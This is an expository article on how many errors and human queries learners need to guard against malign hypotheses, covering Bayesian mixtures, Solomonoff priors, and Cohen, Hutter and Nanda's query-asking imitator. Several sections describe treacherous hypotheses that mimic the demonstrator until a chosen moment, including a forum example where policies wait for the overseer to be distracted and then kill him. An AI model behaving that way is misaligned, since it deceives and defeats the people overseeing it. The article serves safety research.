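# How many errors and human queries it would take to guard against malign hypotheses

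## Hypotheses, deviations and queries

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by predicting what a person, called the demonstrator, would do. The demonstrator deals with a series of situations while the program observes, learns how the demonstrator chooses, and gradually takes over. The program usually keeps many candidate theories of the demonstrator at once and gives more weight to those that have predicted well.

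A candidate that has matched the demonstrator ten thousand times in a row could still predict something else at the one moment when a wrong action does lasting damage. Theorists have proved limits on how often this can happen and on how often the program must stop and query the demonstrator to prevent it. These limits depend on the ratio of the probability the program gives the malign candidates to the probability it gives the correct one, before it sees any data. If that ratio is a thousand to one, the limits may be tolerable, but at 10^30 to one, some of them are useless.

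### A learner and its hypotheses

Suppose the demonstrator is a clerk who approves or refuses payment requests, and the learner is a program meant to take over part of the clerk's work. One request arrives at each time step. A *hypothesis* is a candidate model of the clerk that gives a probability to each possible next action. Some hypotheses are crude ("approves nine requests in ten, whatever they are"). Others are long programs that use the amount, the supplier and the time of year. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022; first released in February 2021), a hypothesis can depend on the whole history of the interaction, not just the latest request.

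Each hypothesis starts with a weight, its *prior* probability, and the weights add up to 1. After the clerk acts, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The new weights are the *posterior* probabilities, and the next step starts from them.

Suppose there are just two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives every request a 90% chance of approval and has prior weight 0.2. Hypothesis B gives 60% and has prior weight 0.8. Before the first request, the *mixture*, or weighted average of the two predictions, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the clerk approves the first request, multiplying each weight by its hypothesis's prediction gives 0.18 for A and 0.48 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73.

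The ratio of A's weight to B's is quicker to follow, and it starts at 1 to 4. Each approval multiplies it by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. Ten approvals in a row bring the ratio to about 14 to 1, which gives A 94% of the weight, and one refusal after that lowers A's share to 78%. In the set-up of Cohen and colleagues, the weights change only on steps where the demonstrator acts, because the learner's own actions give no evidence about the clerk.

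Suppose that A is right about the clerk, and add a third hypothesis that makes the same predictions as A for the first 999 requests. For the thousandth, an urgent payment to a hospital's power supplier, it gives a refusal a probability close to 1. Over the first 999 requests, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of both hypotheses by the same factors, so the ratio between them stays where the prior set it. More evidence of the same kind would not change that ratio, which is why the prior matters so much.

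Here A is the *benign* hypothesis, the one whose predictions we want. In the theorems it is the true model of the demonstrator. The third hypothesis is *malign*. It predicts well to keep its weight, then predicts wrongly at a chosen moment to cause an effect. A *deviation* is a step at which it departs from the benign prediction. An ordinary bad hypothesis such as B is much less of a worry, because it is a little wrong all the time and the evidence steadily lowers its weight.

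Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that malign hypotheses can have weight even when nobody puts them in on purpose, following an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On this argument, some very short programs simulate whole universes, which can contain agents, and an agent that wants to influence the learner's later behaviour has a reason to predict well now. The argument is still in dispute. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take it more seriously but kept many reservations.

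### Weight as a function of length

Nobody can write a prior by hand for millions of hypotheses, let alone infinitely many. The usual solution is to express each hypothesis as a computer program and set its weight by the program's length. A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight of about 2^-L, the probability that L tosses of a fair coin spell out the program. If no program is a prefix of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

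In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the approach to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, whose prediction method converges on any pattern that a computer can generate. No computer can run the full method. Cohen and colleagues give a more manageable version as an example of a prior for their imitator, which can be limited to programs that run in linear time.

Under this rule, every extra bit halves the weight. If the benign program takes 510 bits and a malign one takes 500, their weights are about 2^-510 and 2^-500, a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the malign program. The ratio would be the same at 1,000,510 bits against 1,000,500, because it depends only on the difference in length. For a program of a million bits, a difference of 100 bits is only one part in ten thousand, but it shifts the odds by a factor of about 10^30.

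### The malign ratio and the bit gap

The letters δ and ε used here come from a comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post in which Cohen announced the imitation paper. The *benign weight*, δ (w in the paper), is the prior probability of the benign hypothesis, or a known lower bound on it. The *malign mass*, ε, is the total prior probability of all malign hypotheses, or a known upper bound on it. The commenter concedes that finding values for either is not easy.

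Dividing one by the other gives the *malign ratio*, ε/δ. Since lengths come in bits, it is often handier to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, the *bit gap* b:

b = log₂(ε/δ), so that ε/δ = 2^b.

| Bit gap (b) | Malign ratio (ε/δ) | In round figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a thousand |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | a billion |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | a thousand billion billion billion |

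The bit gap depends on the total weight of the malign hypotheses, because ε adds up over all of them, and not just on the difference in length between two programs. Suppose there are 2^20 malign programs, each 10 bits longer than the benign one. Each has about a thousandth of the benign program's weight, but together they have about a thousand times its weight, so the gap is 10 bits. The gap is negative when the malign hypotheses together weigh less than the benign one.

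Measuring any of this is awkward because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Advocates of the approach find this reassuring, but Sterkenburg does not, because for a given piece of data the difference between two choices of language can be arbitrarily large. That matters a good deal when the quantity of interest is a gap of 20 or 30 bits. A partial answer in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is that most biases of this sort would push ε and δ in the same direction and so leave their ratio roughly unchanged. This is plausible, but nobody there offered a proof.

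### Two budgets

When a malign hypothesis deviates, the other hypotheses may outweigh it. The learner then does what the clerk would have done, and no harm follows. If the learner acts on the deviation, it produces a *malign output*. The learner can also make a *query*, which means it declines to act and hands the step to the clerk.

Queries and malign outputs need separate counts because a query takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a malign output may be impossible to undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. The standard aim is to drive the average loss per step towards zero, which a learner can achieve while still making mistakes forever. They instead score a learner by its chance of getting through the entire run without a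 catastrophe, which is the product of the chances for the individual steps. A learner that is safe with probability 0.999 on each step does very well on average, but has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

The obvious remedy is for the learner to ask for help, but Plaut and colleagues prove that in general it must either keep querying at a steady rate or accept near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. Avoiding both requires an assumption about the demonstrator that makes the demonstrator learnable.

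The trade-off between errors and queries is easiest to see in a simpler problem, where each hypothesis gives a definite yes or no and one of them is always right. A learner that may never make a mistake can query whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree. Every such query eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so with N hypotheses the learner needs at most N − 1 queries. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) reports this bound from earlier work, along with a bound of (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) queries for a learner that may make up to k mistakes. For a million hypotheses, the learner needs at most 999,999 queries if no mistakes are allowed, 2,000 if one is allowed, and 300 if two are.

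That is a very large reduction, and in a fraud filter it would easily justify allowing one mistake. It is worth much less against malign hypotheses, because the one permitted mistake may occur exactly where a malign hypothesis would gain the most from it.

The million hypotheses in this example carry equal weight. If every wrong one were malign, the malign ratio would be 999,999 and the bit gap would be about 20. The learner that never errs needs roughly as many queries as the ratio. A learner whose queries grew only with the bit gap would need around 20. With a gap of 100 bits, the first would need 10^30 queries and the second 100. So for any learning rule, it matters a great deal whether the number of queries or malign outputs grows with the bit gap or with the ratio.

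The size of the gap matters just as much, and opinions on it differ widely. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant put significant probability on a ratio of 2^100 or more. Cohen guessed there that the intended model is shorter than an effective treacherous one, which would make the gap negative for that pair of models.

### Realizability

All of this assumes *realizability*, which means that the learner's list includes the benign hypothesis with a weight above zero. Three learning rules depend on this assumption: a predictor that mixes all its hypotheses and never asks, the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, and a query rule that uses a known cap on the malign mass. Without realizability, δ is zero, the malign ratio has no finite value, and the bounds for these rules give no guarantee.

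The assumption that the list includes a correct hypothesis is less demanding than it might seem in one respect, because the hypothesis only has to give the right probabilities for the clerk's decisions, not predict each one. Size is no obstacle in principle either, since the learner can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, as the forum post notes. But the probabilities have to be exactly right at every step, even though the clerk's choices may depend on things the learner never observes, such as a bad night's sleep or a phone call. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is infeasible in many real settings, and that some mismatch between a computational model and the actual demonstrator will always remain. They leave the case of an approximately correct hypothesis to later research, but suggest that if the best approximation on the list seldom causes a given bad event,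 the imitator plausibly seldom will either.

Zhang and Chaudhuri give a firmer but discouraging result for the simpler yes-or-no problem. They suppose that the best hypothesis on the list is wrong at most l times, and they construct a finite set of hypotheses for which any learner that makes only finitely many queries can be forced into at least l mistakes. If the best available model of the clerk is wrong five times, then in the worst case the learner is also wrong at least five times, no matter how many queries it makes, as long as the number is finite.

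## A predictor that mixes all hypotheses and never asks

The simplest way to use a list of hypotheses is to act on their weighted average and never ask. For each payment request, the learner computes the mixture's probabilities of approval and refusal, samples a decision from them, and carries it out. At the end of the day, after the decisions have taken effect, the clerk marks the right decision for each request, and the learner uses all of these answers to update the hypotheses' weights.

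Suppose for now that the clerk is perfectly predictable, so that the benign hypothesis always gives the right decision probability 1.

### Why the total loss has a limit

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is its *logarithmic loss*, the base-2 logarithm of 1/m, where m is the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is 1 bit when m is 1/2, 10 bits when m is 1/1,024, and zero when m is 1.

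When the right answer comes in, Bayes' rule divides the benign hypothesis's weight by m. If the mixture gave the right answer a probability of 1/2, the benign weight doubles, so every bit of loss buys one doubling. The weight starts at δ and can never exceed 1, which leaves room for only so many doublings:

total loss ≤ log₂(1/δ) bits.

The loss limits the errors because the learner's chance of a wrong answer at any step is 1 − m, which is never more than ln(1/m). Summed over all steps, these chances come to at most ln(1/δ), however long the learner runs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the result in this form.

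If the benign program is 510 bits long, the loss is at most 510 bits. Suppose the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of 2^-410, a gap of 100 bits, and behave well at first. Ordinary bad hypotheses hold nearly all the remaining weight, and ruling them out uses about 410 bits of the limit. Only the benign and malign hypotheses are then left, and the benign weight can double only 100 more times. In general, the malign hypotheses can account for at most log₂(1 + ε/δ) bits, which is approximately the gap in bits when the gap is large.

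*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that the bound on total errors can be nearly useless, as when it guarantees fewer than a million, while the number of errors still to come may be tiny, because it depends on how complex the truth is given the data already seen. That data can therefore reduce the 410-bit part of the loss, but not the other 100 bits, because the malign hypotheses fit it equally well.

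The step from a bound on loss to a bound on errors also works for the malign hypotheses. The expected number of malign outputs is at most ln(1 + ε/δ), which is 69.3 for a gap of 100 bits. Ordinary hypotheses still on the list cannot raise this bound, because they only reduce the malign share.

### Three attacks at a gap of 100 bits

In each of these cases the ordinary hypotheses have already gone, and the malign mass is 2^100 times the benign weight.

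**(a) One hypothesis rules out the right answer.** A single malign hypothesis holds all the malign mass and gives zero probability to approving the hospital's urgent payment. The mixture's probability for approval is then about 8 × 10^-31, so the learner refuses the payment. That evening the clerk marks the refusal as wrong, and the malign hypothesis's weight drops to zero permanently. One deviation and one malign output have used up all 100 bits.

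**(b) One hypothesis hedges.** The malign hypothesis now gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 whenever it deviates. Each deviation costs it one bit, so its lead over the benign hypothesis halves, from 2^100 to 2^99 and so on, and after 100 deviations the two are level. While the malign hypothesis dominates, each deviation has an even chance of becoming a malign output, which makes about 50. (The exact sum, including the few deviations that still succeed after the lead has gone, is 50.25.)

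A lone hypothesis can do better than 50 by hedging more.

| Probability it gives the right answer | Loss per deviation (bits) | Deviations | Expected malign outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | about 660 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | about 6,900 | 69 |

With this attack, the hypothesis can't control which deviations succeed, and at 0.99 only one in a hundred does. Attack (a) is therefore the bigger worry if one moment matters far more than all the others.

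**(c) Many hypotheses deviate once each.** Now N malign hypotheses share the mass equally, and each rules out the right answer once, at a time of its own. Suppose that malign mass r remains when one of them deviates. Its share of the total weight, and so its chance of producing a malign output, is

(ε/N) / (δ + r).

The hypothesis then drops out, r falls by ε/N, and the process repeats with the next one. If N is far larger than the malign ratio, each drop of ε/N is tiny compared with δ, and the sum of these chances is almost exactly the area under the curve 1/(δ + r) between r = 0 and r = ε. That area is ln(1 + ε/δ), or about 69.

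However, with one deviation per step, meeting the condition on N would take more than 10^30 steps, which is more requests than any payment office will process. For any realistic N, the sum is very close to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 14 for a million hypotheses and 21 for a billion. A lone hypothesis that hedges at 0.9 therefore does much better than hypotheses that take turns.

The many hypotheses can catch up by deviating in groups. If 1% of the remaining malign mass deviates at each turn, the mixture makes the same predictions as it would with one hypothesis that hedges at 0.99, and the total again reaches 69 after about 6,900 turns. The mixture depends only on the total weight behind each answer, whether that weight comes from one hypothesis or 2^100. Splitting the malign mass can change when the malign outputs occur, but it cannot push their expected total above 69.

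A learner could also take the mixture's most probable answer every time instead of picking at random. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a short proof of an error bound for this case. When the learner errs, the right answer had a probability of at most 1/2, so each error adds at least one bit to its log loss. The learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/δ) errors, and the malign hypotheses can cause at most 100 here. The paper also shows that for some sets of hypotheses no predictor can guarantee fewer errors.

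Under this rule, attack (c) almost disappears, because a hypothesis that deviates alone cannot outweigh all the others until it is the last one left. Attack (b) fails at exactly 1/2, where the benign hypothesis decides the output, but produces 92 malign outputs at 0.49.

### What the count assumes

A few dozen malign outputs is small next to a ratio of 10^30, but the derivation doesn't limit the harm each one does. Hutter assumes there is a largest possible loss. If a learner that knew the clerk perfectly would lose nothing, his bound allows a learner that minimises its expected loss to lose up to 2 ln(1/δ) times that amount. For the malign part at a gap of 100 bits, the multiple is 139. The bound would therefore allow 139 hospital power cuts if that were the worst possible mistake, or £1.39 million in losses if the worst mistake cost £10,000.

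Telling the learner about the stakes gives limited protection. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a doctor rightly treats a patient who has a 10% chance of cancer, because a missed cancer is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary treatment. In attack (a), however, the right answer has a probability of 8 × 10^-31. The learner would choose it only if a wrongful refusal were about 10^30 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

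The bound also requires the clerk to mark every decision. If the clerk marks a random tenth of them, the hypothesis in attack (a) can keep deviating until one of its deviations is marked, which allows it about ten malign outputs on average instead of one. If it can predict which decisions the clerk will skip, it can produce an unlimited number of malign outputs.

Hutter also assumes that the learner's actions do not influence what comes next. The error count still holds without this assumption, because the doubling argument works for whatever requests arrive. But a wrong refusal may lead to requests that the clerk would never have faced. Cohen and colleagues designed their imitator, which asks for help, to address this problem.

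The result is also weaker if the clerk is partly unpredictable. Suppose that the clerk is undecided about some requests and refuses half of them, and that a malign hypothesis puts the chance of refusal at 51%. Each such deviation uses up only about 0.0003 bits on average, so a limit of 100 bits allows some 346,000 of them. They yield about 3,500 extra refusals, far more than 69. Hutter's general bound allows for this, since the number of extra errors it permits grows with the square root of the number that a perfectly informed predictor would make. Such small shifts, in cases that could have gone either way, are a poor way to cause a disaster, but they might still benefit someone who profits from refusals.

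When the clerk is unpredictable, chance can also favour a wrong hypothesis, but this matters less. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, show that a wrong hypothesis has at most a 1/c chance of ever improving its odds against the true one by a factor of c. A malign hypothesis therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of gaining 10 bits, a factor of 1,024, by luck.

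The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the learner computes the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor that only approximates the mixture, as a trained network might. Its average extra log loss compared with the mixture, in bits, on data drawn from the mixture is called η. The predictor's total squared error can exceed the mixture's by order η/δ, and Li and Teng prove that this term is unavoidable in the worst case.

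To illustrate the construction with numbers, let δ be about one in a billion, and suppose the mixture assigns about the same probability to the clerk's actual record of decisions. A predictor could toss a coin for each of the next million decisions after that record and follow the mixture everywhere else. Each toss adds at most one bit to the predictor's shortfall, but only in about a billionth of cases, so the average shortfall over the whole run is at most about a thousandth of a bit. The predictor's average performance would be almost perfect, yet it would get about half a million of this clerk's decisions wrong. The exact mixture would be expected to make at most 21 errors over the same run.

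The work is very recent, and Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised. They also show that the damage is small on average, with an expected extra squared error of at most 0.69η if the clerk is drawn at random according to the prior. This bound gives little assurance when the benign hypothesis has a very low prior weight, the case considered here.

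### Following the single most probable hypothesis

Mixing a huge list of hypotheses takes a lot of computation. A learner could use less by following whichever hypothesis currently has the most weight. Poland and Hutter prove that this learner's total squared error is also finite, but their bound is of order 1/δ, while the mixture's is ln(1/δ). If the benign weight δ is one in a million, the mixture's bound is about 14, and the other learner's is between 2 million and 32 million, depending on the exact version of the rule.

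They also give an example in which the larger bound is accurate. The true sequence is an endless run of ones, and the list holds N hypotheses of equal weight. One of them predicts ones forever, and each of the others switches to zeros at a different time. At each of the first N − 1 steps, some surviving hypothesis predicts a zero and has as much weight as the true one. A predictor that compares only the best hypothesis for each answer therefore gives the wrong answer a probability of 1/2 at each of these steps.

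The same thing can happen with the clerk. Suppose there are 1,000 malign hypotheses, each with about twice the benign weight, and they deviate one at a time, from heaviest to lightest. A learner that always follows the heaviest remaining hypothesis acts on every deviation and produces 1,000 malign outputs. A learner that picks at random from the mixture produces about 7. One that takes the mixture's most probable answer produces one, when only the last malign hypothesis and the benign one remain.

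The mixture does so much better because it adds up the weight of all the hypotheses that give the same answer. When the first malign hypothesis deviates, the 999 that will deviate later still predict the clerk correctly, so their weight adds to that of the benign hypothesis. A learner that follows the leader uses only the hypothesis with the most weight, so each error removes one malign hypothesis and the next takes its place. This continues until no malign hypothesis outweighs the benign one. Up to ε/δ of them can outweigh it at the start, which is about 10^30 for a gap of 100 bits. Splitting the malign mass among more hypotheses hardly affects a mixture, but it can make a learner that follows the leader produce a malign output at every step of the run instead of only once.

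Poland and Hutter say that a large total error is not always serious. In another of their examples, where every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, the total is also of order 1/δ, but the individual errors shrink steadily, which they consider tolerable in practice. In the example with ones and zeros, the error stays large for about 1/δ steps, which they call critical. Malign hypotheses that delay their errors until a chosen moment belong with this second example. Poland and Hutter also say that much of machine learning follows the leader, at least approximately, because fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is a search for one good hypothesis, which then makes all the predictions.

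## An imitator that asks when its top models disagree

A learner that always acts on its mixture will eventually act on a deviation if the malign hypotheses carry enough weight. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having the learner hand the request to the clerk whenever the plausible hypotheses disagree about it.

Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a self-driving program got a new car after every crash. A payment office has no restarts, so the imitator must avoid serious mistakes while still learning.

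### The rule

The imitator first ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The hypotheses it keeps form the *top set*. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α lets more hypotheses in.

The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover, θ, is the probability that the imitator queries the clerk instead.

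If hypotheses A and B from the first example have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and α is 0.1, both are in the top set. A gives approval a probability of 90% and B gives it 60%, so the lower probability is 60%. For refusal, the lower probability is A's 10%. The imitator therefore approves with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10%, and queries with the remaining 30%.

If A is the true model, the clerk alone would refuse 10% of requests. With the imitator in place, the office refuses 13%, because the clerk also refuses a tenth of the requests that come back as queries. In general, while the true model is in the top set, the chance of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the clerk alone. The chance therefore never more than doubles, and it stays at zero for any action the clerk would never take.

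This changes the outcome of the attacks described earlier. Suppose again that the malign mass is 2^100 times the benign weight, and set α to 2^-110, about a thousandth of the benign weight. If a single malign hypothesis gives zero probability to approving the hospital's payment, and the benign one gives zero to refusing it, the lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to query. The clerk approves the payment, which eliminates the malign hypothesis after one query and with no malign output.

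The hypothesis that hedges at 1/2 lasts longer. Each query about one of its deviations halves its weight relative to the benign hypothesis. This ratio must fall from 2^100 to 2^-110 before the hypothesis leaves the top set, which takes 210 queries. The hypothesis still causes no malign outputs, compared with about 50 under the mixture.

The imitator does worse than the mixture when the shift is small. The earlier hypothesis gives refusal a probability of 51% where the clerk refuses half the time. The lowest probabilities are then 50% for refusal and 49% for approval, so the imitator queries the clerk 1% of the time and the office ends up refusing 50.5% of requests. Each query gives about 0.0003 bits of evidence against the hypothesis, so removing it takes about 728,000 queries spread over 73 million requests. By then the office has made about 364,000 extra refusals, compared with about 3,500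 under the mixture. The mixture does better because the clerk marks all of the mixture's decisions, whereas the imitator learns only from the one request in a hundred that it hands over.

### How low α has to be

All of this depends on the true model staying in the top set, and bad luck can push it out. Suppose B is the true model and α is still 0.1. If the first nine queries all end in approval, which happens about 1% of the time, B's share of the weight drops to 9.4% and the imitator discards it. Only A is left, so there is no disagreement, and the imitator never queries again or gets the evidence that would have corrected it. It will approve 90% of requests forever.

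Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues limits this risk. The probability that the true model stays in the top set at every step is at least

1 − α/δ.

The true model is always in the top set while its posterior weight is at least α. The reciprocal of that weight starts at 1/δ and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/δ. For B, which has a prior weight of 0.8, the chance of being dropped is therefore at most 12.5%. If the clerk is perfectly predictable, the true model never loses weight, so any α up to δ is safe.

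In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman worked through an example in which α is too high. There are 10^10 candidate policies with equal prior weight, and one of them is the demonstrator's. The demonstrator keeps a hammer to smash the agent if it misbehaves. Each of the other policies plans towards its own goal, but they all foresee that the demonstrator would use the hammer, so they copy the demonstrator exactly until the demonstrator is distracted. Then they all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator.

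Up to then the policies have made identical predictions, so their weights are still equal. The nth-ranked policy therefore has 1/n of the combined weight of the top n policies. If α is 10^-4, the cut-off comes at the ten-thousandth policy. Ties are ordered arbitrarily, so the true policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the top set. If it is missing, the top set is unanimous, and the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking.

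After the demonstrator is killed, the imitator's queries go unanswered, and it treats the silence as the demonstrator's choice. Policies that predicted silence therefore gain weight. Holtman points out that the mathematics then describes a demonstrator who intended to be killed all along.

Theorem 2 gives no protection here, because 1 − α/δ is about −1,000,000. But with α at 10^-11, every policy is in the top set, including the true one. The synchronised attack then triggers a single query, and the answer eliminates all the other policies.

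Another participant suggested that malign hypotheses could make their malign predictions only after the true model had dropped out of the top set. Cohen replied that the true model won't drop out if α is low enough, but would do so soon if α is too high.

So the safety of the scheme depends on choosing α well below δ. Cohen and colleagues recommend a gap of a few orders of magnitude, but the designer has to estimate δ, and they say they have no general guidance on how to do so. The designer could make α extremely small, but the imitator would then be more cautious and keep querying the human for longer.

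### The bound on queries

Theorem 1 limits the asking. If |A| is the number of available actions and θ is the query probability at each step, then the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, forever, is at most

|A| × α^-3 × (24/δ + 12).

The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. The proof limits the squared disagreement among the top hypotheses on the steps where the clerk acts. The clerk acts with probability θ, and θ times θ² is θ³.

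If every hypothesis gives a definite answer, the query probability θ is always 0 or 1, so cubing it changes nothing and the theorem limits the expected number of queries directly. Otherwise, the theorem allows the number of queries to grow without limit, provided they become rarer. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t means about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 2 million in the first trillion, but the cubed probabilities never add up to more than about 2.6. In the attack with a 51% refusal rate, the 728,000 queries add only 73 to the sum of cubes.

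The three factors of 1/α come from using the error of an average to bound the errors of the hypotheses in it. Cohen and colleagues first show that a weighted average of the top few hypotheses converges on the truth, with a total squared error of order 1/δ. A hypothesis with a share of only α can be wrong by up to 1/α times as much as the average moves when that hypothesis is added, and squaring gives 1/α². The third factor arises because the top set can contain as many as 1/α hypotheses.

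Since α must be below δ, the bound effectively grows as 1/δ⁴. For a 1% risk of losing the true model, α is δ/100, and the bound with two actions is about 5 × 10^7/δ⁴. Each extra bit in the benign program's length multiplies the bound by 16, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a trillion. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing. They describe their derivation as circuitous and don't know whether a better bound exists.

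### The travel agency

They also ran the imitator on a small example in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses.

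A client quits when the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than a hundred times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^-14 and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It made an average of 486.75 queries per run (± 52.63), and no client quit in any run. Clients want a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations and made the rest itself. The sample is small, with sixty clients in total, but the result is good for a learner that started with no information about the clients' preferences.

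The weights printed for step 1,000 of one run show the imitator's caution. By then the employee had answered 44 queries about the second client. The best-supported hypothesis gave one combination of features a probability of 2/9. Another hypothesis, about four million times less probable, gave it 1/9. Because that hypothesis was still in the top set, the imitator chose the combination with probability 1/9 and assigned the remaining probability to querying the employee.

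The same weights fit a uniform prior exactly, so δ is 1/531,441. Theorem 2 then puts the chance of ever losing the true model at no more than about five in a billion. For Theorem 1 there are 17 actions, the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing, and the bound comes to

17 × 10^42 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10^50.

An imitator that queried at every step would reach a sum of only 32,768. The theorem's bound is therefore uninformative for this run, and for any run shorter than 10^50 steps. A computer that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10^26 steps. Raising α to δ/100 lowers the bound to about 3 × 10^31, which is still too large to be useful.

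The bound on harmful events has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that any sequence of events that is unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true model stays in the top set and nobody treats an action differently according to who chose it. The bound depends on the figure from Theorem 1, so with the travel agency's numbers it covers only events that would have a probability below about 10^(−2.7 × 10^19) with the demonstrator in charge. The step-by-step limit is far more useful. It ensures that the imitator at most doubles the chance of any action, although doublings can compound over a long sequence.

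Cohen thought, but had not proved, that it should be possible to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a small percentage of the demonstrator's own. He was 75% confident that the dependence on the prior was a weakness of the proof and not of the imitator.

### Why the imitator did so much better than its bound

The number of queries can be estimated from the wrong hypotheses that are hardest to remove, which mistake a probability of 1/3 for 2/3, or the reverse, on a single feature. Each query about that client gives an average of 1/3 of a bit of evidence against them. They leave the top set once they fall behind by a factor of 10^14, or 46.5 bits, which takes about 140 queries. One query tests all four of a client's features at once, so three clients need about 420 queries. The recorded average of 487 is a little higher, as one would expect if the imitator has to wait for each client's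 slowest feature.

On this estimate, making α ten times smaller adds about 30 queries, although it multiplies the bound in Theorem 1 by 1,000. A very cautious α therefore requires very few extra queries against hypotheses like these.

But these are all ordinary bad hypotheses. None of the 531,441 behaves perfectly for a thousand steps and then deviates once. The experiment shows that the imitator learns quickly when no hypotheses are malign, but it doesn't show how many queries the imitator would need if some were, a case that a theorem also has to cover.

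### A list that forces N queries

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave a simple case in which a learner can't avoid making a very large number of queries. The learner has N equally likely hypotheses about a predictable human, one of which is right. It faces N decisions, and a mistake on any of them could be catastrophic.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the human is the clerk. At almost every decision, one bad hypothesis predicts that the usual action would be a disaster, while the other 998 bad ones agree with the clerk. At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same disastrous action and only the benign hypothesis recommends against it.

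Either way, the learner sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the rest. It can't follow the majority, because the one that disagrees might be the benign hypothesis, and it can't follow that one, because it is usually wrong. So the learner has to ask, and the answer normally removes just one hypothesis. If the special decision comes halfway through, the learner will have made about 500 queries by the time the clerk's answer removes all the remaining bad hypotheses at once. If it comes near the end, the total is close to 1,000.

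The benign weight here is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/δ. No cleverer rule could avoid this without using some further fact about the hypotheses. Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that the bound he had proved was worse. The two results leave a wide range for the true worst case:

| Benign weight (δ) | Queries if each one doubles the benign weight | Queries in Christiano's example, at most about | Theorem 1 (two actions, α = δ/100) |
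|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 2^-20 | 20 | 1 million | 6 × 10^31 |
| 2^-30 | 30 | 1 billion | 6 × 10^43 |
| 2^-100 | 100 | 10^30 | 10^128 |

A better proof might bring the last column down, but it could never bring it below the third.

Christiano also guessed that the correct model of a human probably has a prior weight below 2^-(10^14), although he gave no calculation for the figure. If the number of queries is proportional to 1/δ, a weight that small would make it a number with about 30 trillion digits.

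### How far early data helps

Cohen thought the example was a preposterous description of how learning would start. He argued that if the first thing the learner saw was the paragraph he was typing, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one would have predicted some other paragraph, so that one observation would eliminate them all. While queries keep eliminating hypotheses at that rate, the benign weight at least doubles with each query, and the total number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, as in the second column of the table.

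Even the logarithm is large if Christiano's guess is right. At one doubling per query, a weight of 2^-(10^14) needs 10^14 queries to reach a reasonable level, which would take about three million years at one query a second. The real number could be much smaller when each answer is a whole paragraph, because a paragraph can rule out far more than half of the hypotheses. A clerk who only approves or refuses gives the learner much less information per query.

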